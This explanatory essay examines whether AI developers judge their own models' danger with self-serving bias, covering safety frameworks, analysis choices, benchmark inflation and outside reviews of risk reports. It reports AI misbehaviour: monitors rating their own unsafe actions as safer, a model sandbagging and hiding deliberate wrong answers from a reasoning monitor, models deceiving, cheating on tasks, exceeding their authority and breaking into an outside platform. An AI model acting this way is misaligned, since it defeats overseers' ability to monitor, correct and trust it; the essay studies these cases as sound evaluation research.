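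The wording matters because Anthropic's own verdict on whether a model has crossed this threshold helps determine whether an outside review is compulsory. Anthropic must commission one if its risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also request a review at any time.

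OpenAI has sometimes resolved doubt against its own commercial interest, by treating a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level of danger in its framework. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating.

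This is good evidence that a developer doesn't always use its freedom to reassure itself. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the verdict could have been very expensive. However, OpenAI controls the consequences. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became this dangerous, and it was doing so while it assessed Astra. A company may find it easier to give a frank verdict if it can also decide what follows from it. The verdict still placed a burden on OpenAI, since Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

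### Who gives the verdict

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they name makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and can make a decision without consulting them. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must approve a risk report in advance only if it relies heavily on the argument that the company's models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

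Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't name. The governance chapter of its safety framework is one paragraph long. A newsletter article, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the chapter thin and criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgement. Google DeepMind writes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

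The people who make these decisions work for companies that earn money from releases. Anthropic requires that outside reviewers, and everyone above them in their organisation, have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone who works there. The company's own experts, who draft the risk report, could not meet this standard, and neither could the two people who approve it.

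How much developers gain from a favourable verdict also depends on what an unfavourable one would trigger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development if a model was about to reach the next level of danger and the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, the company has said that it can't promise to follow its strictest recommendations alone while competitors carry on. An unfavourable verdict is now less likely to force a pause, so the company has less reason to avoid reaching one. This may make the company more honest in its verdicts, but those verdicts also have less effect on what it does.

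Colleagues provide some check on the decision-makers. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full risk report, and staff can report violations of the policy anonymously. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. Colleagues may spot mistakes the decision-makers missed, but they work for the same company and may want the same result.

### What the public sees, and how soon errors surface

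For major releases, OpenAI publishes what it tested, the results and its reasons for releasing the model, although it may shorten or remove parts. Anthropic discloses each redaction in its risk reports and aims to give a brief reason. Google DeepMind aims to tell governments if a model poses a serious danger that the company hasn't dealt with, but it makes few firm promises about disclosure.

A company's choice of results can change how dangerous a model looks. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, found that most developers reported tests either with their safeguards or without them, but not both. They compared two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, which both correctly answered 70 to 75% of questions on potentially dangerous chemistry. When they rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half of them, and o1 with fewer than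 15%. Reporting only the models' knowledge would have made them look equally dangerous. These are old models, and OpenAI and Anthropic now describe both abilities and safeguards in their policies.

How soon a wrong verdict would come to light depends on the danger being evaluated. Some cybersecurity failures show up quickly, as when one of OpenAI's own evaluations led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but a mistaken verdict on biological weapons may never be exposed.

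The companies revisit their own safety judgements. Anthropic reassesses its models in each new risk report, and OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. But these reviews mostly consist of the same organisation judging the same kind of evidence again.

### Choosing among five analyses

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of analysis can matter. Suppose a developer counts a model as dangerous if it scores above 50. One model's true score is 54, but chance typically shifts each measurement by 4 points, which is called the standard error. The true score is therefore one standard error above the threshold.

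The testers could defensibly count unfinished attempts as failures or leave them out, and include or exclude tasks on which a tool malfunctioned. Suppose choices like these allow five different analyses, each right on average. If the testers commit to one in advance, it will wrongly put the model below 50 about 16% of the time.

Suppose the testers report whichever analysis gives the lowest score. If the five are independent and their errors follow a bell curve, the lowest is on average 1.16 standard errors below the truth. The average reported score is then 54 − 1.16 × 4, or about 49.3, so a dangerous model looks safe. At least one of the five will be below 50 in 58% of cases. Testers who stop as soon as one analysis looks reassuring will get a reassuring result just as often, and they may sincerely believe they have found the right method.

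Real analyses overlap, because they mostly use the same test runs. If those runs happened to go badly for the model, all five scores will be too low. This weakens the effect, because the scores are closer together and there is less to gain by choosing among them. If *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two analyses, the lowest of five is on average this far below the truth:

1.16 × √(1 − *r*) standard errors

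| What the testers report | Average reported score | Chance of a score below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One analysis chosen in advance | 54.0 | 16% |
| Lowest of five, independent | 49.3 | 58% |
| Lowest of five, *r* = 0.5 | 50.7 | 41% |
| Lowest of five, *r* = 0.8 | 51.9 | 30% |

Even when the analyses overlap heavily, choosing the lowest score nearly doubles the chance of false reassurance. This matters mainly when the model's true score is near the threshold. If the true score were 62, three standard errors above the threshold of 50, even the lowest score from five independent analyses would fall below the threshold less than 1% of the time.

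The calculation assumes that the analyses differ only by chance, but some choices consistently push the score in one direction. For example, Google DeepMind's score on AI research skills rose almost fivefold when the company counted several attempts. With differences that large, the choice of method can decide the result even if every analysis uses the same data.

A pass mark set in advance doesn't solve this problem, because the testers can still choose how to calculate the score they compare with it. Developers could therefore choose the most reassuring analysis without breaking their rules or reporting a false number, though none of this is evidence that they do.

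### When a model grades itself

AI models also judge other models' work, and sometimes their own. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development at the company and have AI search the records for problems. OpenAI lists using an AI monitor to watch a model's actions as a possible safeguard, but doesn't specify that the monitor must be a different model. A model that monitors itself may be too lenient.

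*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by showing them the same action both in a new conversation, as something to assess, and as their own previous step. Models often rated the action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own, and the bias was strongest when they really had just produced it.

*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier summary of what appears to be the same project, covers ten models and 4,500 samples, including moral dilemmas, factual questions and computer tasks. After the researchers forced models to click a link in a fraudulent email, the models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

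The effect can be much larger than that. In one experiment by Khullar and colleagues, hidden instructions in a set of files led models to write insecure code. The models were five times as likely to approve this code when it appeared to be their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had leaked them itself. Reversals this extreme were five to ten times more common in the model's favour than against it.

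The models also became worse at telling good work from bad. If you picked one working and one faulty piece of code at random, a model assessing them in a new conversation would rate the working one higher about 99% of the time. When the model rated code in the same response in which it wrote it, the figure fell to 89%, mainly because it overrated faulty code. Giving models more time to reason did not consistently help.

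A developer could easily miss this bias. Telling a model that it wrote something had little effect, and the bias was weak or absent when the example came from another model or a person. Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of such examples, so a monitor could do well on the test and still be too lenient about its own actions.

Models can also favour themselves by name. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked three models to match positive and negative words with their own names or a competitor's. On the companies' public websites, all three strongly preferred their own names, with effect sizes from 1.1 to 5.2. The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through the interface for software developers, where it wasn't told which model it was. The preference returned when they told GPT-4o its name. When they told it that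 it was a competitor, it preferred the competitor's name.

This is only analogous to human self-serving bias. People can't exchange their identity for a rival's, and a model has no shares or career to protect. Some of the leniency may come from familiarity, since other researchers cited by Khullar and colleagues found that models prefer text they would be likely to write. Much of the bias also disappears if the tester moves the action to a new conversation, whereas a person would still remember doing the work. So these findings aren't evidence about whether human testers are biased, but they do show another way an evaluation can go wrong.

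When a model grades itself, the direction of its bias depends on the question. Underrating the risk of its own actions makes the model look safer, which suits the developer, but overrating its own answers on a dangerous-capability evaluation raises its score and makes it look more dangerous.

### Which conditions for inflation developers meet

The table applies the conditions from the research on people to developers' staff. It also includes having a side and slow feedback, two conditions for which there was evidence elsewhere. "Met" means the condition is present, which doesn't by itself show that a verdict is biased.

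| Condition | Present at developers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vague criteria | Met for verdicts, partly met for scores | Thresholds depend on phrases such as "meaningful" assistance, but many tests have fixed marking |
| Subjective scoring | Partly met | Software marks some tests, and experts give their impressions in others |
| Little experience or knowledge | Partly met | Testers are specialists, but the dangers are new |
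| Complex task | Met | A verdict combines many kinds of evidence |
| Threat to self-image | Partly met | A bad result can reflect badly on the developer's work, but doesn't always |
| Trait that people consider important | Met | The companies publicly commit themselves to safety |
| Having a side | Met | Employees test and approve their own company's models |
| Payment for accuracy | Unknown | The frameworks don't link pay to correct verdicts, and payment didn't remove the bias in experiments |
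| Overconfident peers | Unknown | It depends on how confident testers are in private |
| Hard task, judging one's own work | Met | Testers must judge whether their own tests were good enough |
| Hard task, comparing oneself with others | Mostly not met | Thresholds describe abilities, and competitors matter mainly for the choice of safeguards |
| Poor performance | Unknown | There is no agreed measure of how good testers are |
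| Slow feedback | Met for biology, partly met for cyberattacks | Some break-ins come to light quickly, but a wrong verdict on weapons may never do so |

Of the conditions thought to produce self-serving bias, vague criteria and having a side have the best experimental support, and both are present when developers judge their own models. It is harder to tell whether a bad result threatens their self-image. A model that can do the work of a leading biologist may be dangerous, but it is also an achievement for the people who built it, and pride might make them readier to believe a high score. A finding that the model deceives its users gives them nothing to be proud of. If wounded pride distorts developers' judgement, it should therefore do so more in tests of how a model behaves than in tests of what it can do.

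## Which results serve the developer, and whether published scores lean that way

Self-serving bias would push scores up on some tests and down on others. On an ordinary benchmark, a standard test of skills such as mathematics or programming, a high score helps sell the model. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes such tests as a "lever for marketing". According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on benchmarks such as ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, a high score can mean extra safeguards or a delayed launch. A biased developer would therefore probably put more effort into elicitation on ordinary benchmarks than on dangerous-capability evaluations.

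Independent reruns suggest that developers' scores on ordinary benchmarks are one to five percentage points too high on average. There is much less evidence on the other half of the prediction, and it is mixed.

### One developer, both kinds of test

Two choices that OpenAI made with its GPT-4 models fit the prediction. When it launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Chan explains that OpenAI prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step but compared it with models tested without such a prompt. When tested the same way as the other models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

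OpenAI's other choice was how to test for statistical significance in a study of whether GPT-4 helps people plan a biological weapon. Experts did better with the model at all five stages of the task, and students at three. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate tests, which made the threshold for significance five times stricter, and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the stages belong to one task, and that adding up their scores would have shown a significant benefit for people with some expertise.

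The step-by-step prompt raised a score and the statistical correction made a danger look smaller, so both choices favored OpenAI. But Chan picked them for an article about misleading claims. OpenAI mentioned the prompt in a caption, and the correction is normal practice when tests really are separate.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, fit the prediction less well. Because Astra refuses some questions about dangerous biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives scores that count every refusal as a correct answer. On 60 questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon, counting refusals this way raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. OpenAI could have relied on the lower score if it had wanted the model to look harmless.

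The higher figure placed little extra burden on OpenAI, however, because earlier models had also passed this threshold and the safeguards for that level were already in place. A finding that Astra had reached the next level, Critical, would have been much more burdensome. During the same assessment, OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for Critical and added another, explaining that the new tests were more relevant. Astra stayed below the Critical threshold on all four tests now in use. OpenAI also reported results from the two retired tests one last time, so readers can check whether the switch mattered.

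OpenAI tries hard to get high scores in cybersecurity. For example, it removed a six-hour time limit from one test to see everything Astra could do. On another set of hacking challenges, OpenAI runs each challenge 16 times and reports how often at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A model that solves a challenge 10% of the time would have a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts.

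A high score in cybersecurity also helps to sell a model, so this is weaker evidence against bias than it looks. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by presenting a perfect score on the hacking test ExploitBench as an achievement, next to the model's mathematics results. Further down, it uses the same score as part of the evidence that Astra is dangerous enough to count as Critical. Companies want models that can find flaws in their software, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to test these skills thoroughly.

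The direction of a developer's interest is clearer for tests of how a model behaves, because few customers want a model that deceives them.

| Kind of test | Result that suits the developer | What bias would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark | High score | Best settings and many attempts for its own model, less care with rivals |
| Dangerous biology | Mostly a low score, though scientific skill also sells | Few attempts, refusals counted as failures |
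| Cyberattacks | Unclear: a high score can both sell and delay a model | No clear prediction |
| Deception or disobedience | Little misbehaviour | Easy tests, or tests similar to the model's training |

### Reruns of a science test

The simplest way to check for inflated scores is to run the same test again. The research group Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, on eight models released between 2023 and 2025.

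| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But the standard error of its own scores was typically about 2.7 points, so its test could only have detected overstatements of more than five points.

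Combining the models gives a more sensitive test. Mistral's figure came from an outside evaluator, so it isn't a self-reported score and should be left out. Six of the other seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch AI found, by 1.1 points on average across all seven. The standard error of that average follows from the standard errors of Epoch AI's seven scores:

√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²) / 7 ≈ 1.0

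The 95% interval is roughly −0.9 to 3.1 points, so the data rule out large average inflation on this test but are compatible with little or none.

The interval may be too wide. If the standard errors described the noise in the gaps correctly, the gaps would typically differ by two or three points, but they differ by only about one. This is probably because the developers and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions, so an unusually easy set would raise both scores and leave the gap unchanged. An interval based only on how much the seven gaps vary runs from about 0.2 to 2.1 points, which would mean that developers' scores are slightly too high. Seven models and one benchmark provide little evidence for choosing between the two intervals.

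Even a real gap of one point need not come from bias, because a rerun can easily score a model too low. In a separate article on why benchmark scores differ, Epoch AI describes running models through outside companies' servers, some of which cut answers short or returned errors. Developers also know which settings suit their own models.

### A larger comparison with a larger gap

Donahue (2026), in *Close, But How Close?*, found a bigger difference. Across 194 pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks, developers' figures averaged 5.0 percentage points higher than independent ones (95% interval 3.51 to 6.55). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies. Donahue did the project for SPAR, an AI safety research fellowship.

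The hard part was finding two scores for the same model on the same test. Donahue collected scores from three public databases, which often use different names for the same thing. SPAR's *How We Built This* describes the steps:

- A language model groups the different names for each company, then the names for each of its models, and rates its confidence in every match.
- If its confidence is below 0.85, it tries again three times. The match stands if all three answers agree.
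- The same procedure matches the names of benchmarks.
- A final check compares how the two sides ran the test. A pair gets the grade Gold if everything matches, Silver if one point is uncertain, and Bronze if the methods clearly differ.

Mistakes in matching could create gaps unrelated to exaggeration. For example, a developer's score might come from a version of the model that reasons for longer than the one tested independently. Donahue's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including arbitrary cut-offs for extreme values and a tendency to select reasoning models. A single language model did the checking, so any systematic mistake it made could affect many pairs.

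The project's pages are also inconsistent about the typical gap. The method page cites a model that scored 83.7% according to its developer and 83.5% in an independent test, and describes this 0.2-point gap as typical of the average. SPAR's main page gives an average of 5.0 points, which is 25 times as large. Both figures could describe the same data if most gaps are tiny and a few are huge. For example, the average would be 5.0 if four in five pairs differed by 0.2 points and the rest by 24.2, though 0.2 would still be typical of the pairs rather than the average. The pages also give different results for the comparison between countries (p = 0.29 and p = 0.13), although neither is significant.

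Scores for the same model can differ by more than 20 points without any dishonesty. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model's score on one benchmark changed by 23 points depending on the software interface. On a programming benchmark, GPT-5's score changed by up to 11% and another model's by up to 15% with a different scaffold, the software that runs a model and gives it tools. Prompts matter much less on simple multiple-choice tests such as GPQA.

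This may be why Donahue's average is higher than the one on GPQA, since his benchmarks probably left more room to choose a favourable setup. The difference fits self-serving bias, because people inflate their self-ratings most when the criteria are loose. But it fits equally well with developers openly using the best setup for their model while outsiders use a standard one. Both comparisons also concern general ability, so they can't show whether developers underestimate their models on dangerous-capability evaluations, or whether the conclusions they draw from their scores are sound, which outside reviewers have examined separately.

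### Rivals' scores

A developer can also make its model look better by comparing it with a weak result for a rival. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 22 of them, the developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports. In only eight did they rerun every model under the same conditions, and only eight reports included any third-party testing. Developers sometimes have to copy scores because they can't get access to the rival model, but readers then can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a better test setup.

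Copied scores can also be out of date. Chan found that when Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model's scores with those OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier. OpenAI had since released a stronger version, which beat Claude on more than half of the benchmarks where both had results. Chan thought the mistake was small and that Anthropic's choice wasn't unreasonable.

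### How Astra's published scores changed

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 gave outsiders an unusual view of how a developer settles on its scores. OpenAI published the announcement shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it, and republished it with several scores changed. Forlini compared archived copies of the page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 are Anthropic models.

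| Test | Model | First version | Changed to | Next evening | Model helped by the first change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims (lower is better) | Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | Astra |
| False claims (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | Sol |
| Advanced mathematics | Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | Astra |
| Advanced mathematics | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | Astra |
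| Hacking, recent flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review | Sol |
| Health | Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | Fable 5.1 |
| Health | Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | Opus 5 |
| Programming | Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% | Astra |

OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points depending on the version of the model and how the test is run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, since the details of a test are often still changing just before a launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious, pointing out that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for their marketing. They also complained that the system card gave almost no details of the test for false claims, not even the number of questions.

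The changes don't all favour OpenAI, and it had undone several of the favourable ones by the next evening. That makes a deliberate plan to make Astra look good less likely, although a journalist was asking questions by then. An unnoticed bias is harder to rule out, because staff may have checked disappointing scores more closely than pleasing ones. Outsiders would need to know which scores OpenAI had rechecked but not changed to detect this.

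A similar question applies to some of the figures that stayed on the page. In OpenAI's current version, Sol scores 5.5% on recent software flaws and Astra scores 39%, so Astra looks about seven times as good. According to a footnote, a limit on the number of steps held Sol back, and it scored 11.5% with looser limits. With that figure, Astra would look about 3.4 times as good.

The choice of setup mattered most on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the abstract reasoning test. OpenAI's headline score for Astra was 99.9%. The organisation behind the benchmark confirmed that score only when Astra had a particularly powerful set of tools. With the standard set, Astra scored 63%, still better than any other public model. OpenAI mentions in a footnote to the announcement that it changed two settings.

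OpenAI did publish comparisons that Astra lost, so it did not pick only flattering tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of academic knowledge, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65%. Astra also ranked below three Anthropic models on Artificial Analysis's overall index.

Meta's Llama 4 model, released in 2025, is a more serious case. Meta denied reports that it had boosted the model's scores by testing an internal version. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini recounts. Llama 4 Maverick also had the largest gap in Epoch AI's rerun, but that gap was 2.8 points, well within the margin of error, and the fudging may not have involved that test. Reruns of publicly available models can therefore miss even deliberate manipulation.

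### Publishing bad news

Developers sometimes publish results that hurt them, so they do not always grade themselves kindly. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one about staying within its authority and one about reporting what it had done.

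These tests measured behaviour, where a bad result is embarrassing and has no obvious commercial use. OpenAI's own staff ran them and acted on the results, so the decision is good evidence that a developer can reach an unwelcome verdict. It is weaker evidence about the company's usual standards, because even a judge biased towards passing models will fail one that does badly enough, and outsiders don't know how many borderline models OpenAI has let through.

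Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI less than it seems. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. A deceptive model could also have driven customers away. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it.

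OpenAI has also disclosed misconduct by its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened, and that the pause and extra safety work delayed Astra by several weeks. The delay hurt OpenAI, but the break-in had an outside victim, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping it quiet.

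OpenAI then built a test, based on the incident, that measures whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when its task is difficult or impossible. Without the usual safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time. OpenAI published this damaging figure in the announcement of Astra, which did so 0% of the time, so the old model's bad result helped advertise the new one. Six days later, OpenAI added to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not prove that a model is reliable, and clarified how the test relates to Astra's training.

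One finding about Astra is less convenient for OpenAI, which relies partly on automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to get questions about dangerous knowledge wrong on purpose and to hide this from the monitor. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such behaviour if Astra tried it. This weakens the case for trusting any low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation, including OpenAI's own.

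OpenAI put a milder version of this finding in Astra's launch announcement, where customers would see it. The result reflects badly on Astra, and OpenAI could not present it as an improvement on an older model's failure. This is probably the clearest case of OpenAI disclosing something about Astra against its own interest. However, the UK government's AI Security Institute had also found that Astra was much better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, so OpenAI was not the only one that knew about the problem.

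### Whether alarm is marketing

Some critics doubt that alarming results are against a developer's interest. A model that is too dangerous to release must be very capable, and that could impress customers and investors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations and launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an unnamed critic of the announcement, who objects that outsiders could not evaluate the model and suspects Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden".

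Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom critics had accused of being too alarmist about Mythos, thought there was a 50/50 chance that people had overstated the model's hacking abilities (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and separated two skills that the debate had often mixed up. One is exploiting a known software flaw. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models equally good because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models came close to full marks.

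The other skill is finding flaws, and here the evidence was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have searched harder. Earlier models might also have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

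Epoch AI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview's abilities were not just hype. Its index isn't fully independent of Anthropic, however, because part of the jump in the model's score comes from a benchmark that Anthropic created and ran itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, provides outside support, as it found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as the journalist Tom Quinn pointed out.

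The review tested whether Anthropic's claims were true, not why Anthropic made them. A company can profit from an accurate but alarming result, or from looking careful. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some work over safety concerns while Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were good enough, as both companies prepared to go public. Investors might see a pause as a sign of responsibility or as lost revenue, so it is hard to say which company's position served it better. An alarming result about hacking is therefore weak evidence that a developer grades itself impartially. An admission that a model deceives people or evades monitoring is better evidence, because it is much harder to turn into a selling point.

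## What outside reviewers found when they checked developers' safety verdicts

Outsiders need to see the evidence behind a developer's verdict to check it, but developers keep much of that evidence private. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, has had access to private evidence at Anthropic several times. In four reviews published in 2025 and 2026, it agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk, but often thought the published evidence was too weak to support that rating. In the latest review, METR also thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed a threshold that the company said they hadn't.

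### A trial run on sabotage

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have lasting dangerous goals.

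For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the unredacted report, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. By publication it had interviewed only one, whose account matched the checklist. METR couldn't directly verify some figures, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models.

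One answer on the checklist turned out to be too favourable. If training penalises a model for suspicious written reasoning, the model may learn to hide its motives, which makes its reasoning a poor guide to what it will do. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Self-serving bias could explain why nobody had questioned the favourable answer earlier. The answer could also have been an honest mistake, and Anthropic did supply the evidence against it.

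An early version of METR's review listed 23 faults. METR rated six of them significant, meaning that they cast real doubt on a claim without changing the main conclusion. After both sides made revisions, 12 faults remained, three of them significant. One concerned Anthropic's argument that a model with bad motives would have to plan in writing how to hide them. METR replied that training could make the hiding habitual, so the model wouldn't need to write anything down. This slightly lowered METR's confidence, but METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

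Anthropic published METR's review together with the one by its own team, according to its announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic reached the same verdict on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers a revised version of the report from March. Anthropic again shared the unredacted text with METR and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the verdict but was uncertain about one of the four main claims behind it, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model could probably recognise the test scenarios as artificial. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and had itself seen Opus 4.6 cheat in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks.

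METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

Some of the unpublished information helped Anthropic's case. For example, the company had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for incentives to seek power, and METR thought the published account was inadequate. Anthropic explained privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had looked through those. METR downgraded its objection, and it dropped several others after similar explanations. A company that chose its evidence only to look good would probably have published more of this information.

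Anthropic also made at least one mistake that exaggerated the danger. It reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a side task during normal work, and called this concerning. It later told METR that the experiment had flaws and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR was slightly reassured about the model, but also slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors.

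### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 also covered the danger that a model could automate scientific research, especially AI research. Anthropic concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6 or any of its less capable models causing a catastrophe in this way was very low. Opus 4.6 scored close to the maximum on most of the company's automated tests, so they could no longer support this conclusion, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

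METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with this result:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would have been the same as if they had all put it at zero.
- Five employees did not choose that answer at first. Three thought it likely that the model could replace a researcher within three months, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five, and four changed their answers.
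- The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted this as a no.
- The survey opened by telling employees that Anthropic would use it to help rule the threshold in or out. The table containing the main question was labelled as being about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

Anthropic said that the five employees had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, but had no reason to think anyone had strongly pressured the employees.

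Questioning only the alarming answers can skew a survey even if nobody is pressured to change their answer. Suppose eight of 16 people believe a model is dangerous and eight believe it is safe, but two on each side misread the question and give the opposite answer. The mistakes cancel out, so the count is still eight to eight. If the company then contacts only the people who answered "dangerous", the two who misread the question will correct themselves. The count becomes six to ten, because the two mistakes on the other side remain. This happens even though everyone answered honestly and the company removed only real errors. The procedure applies the double standard that Gilovich described.

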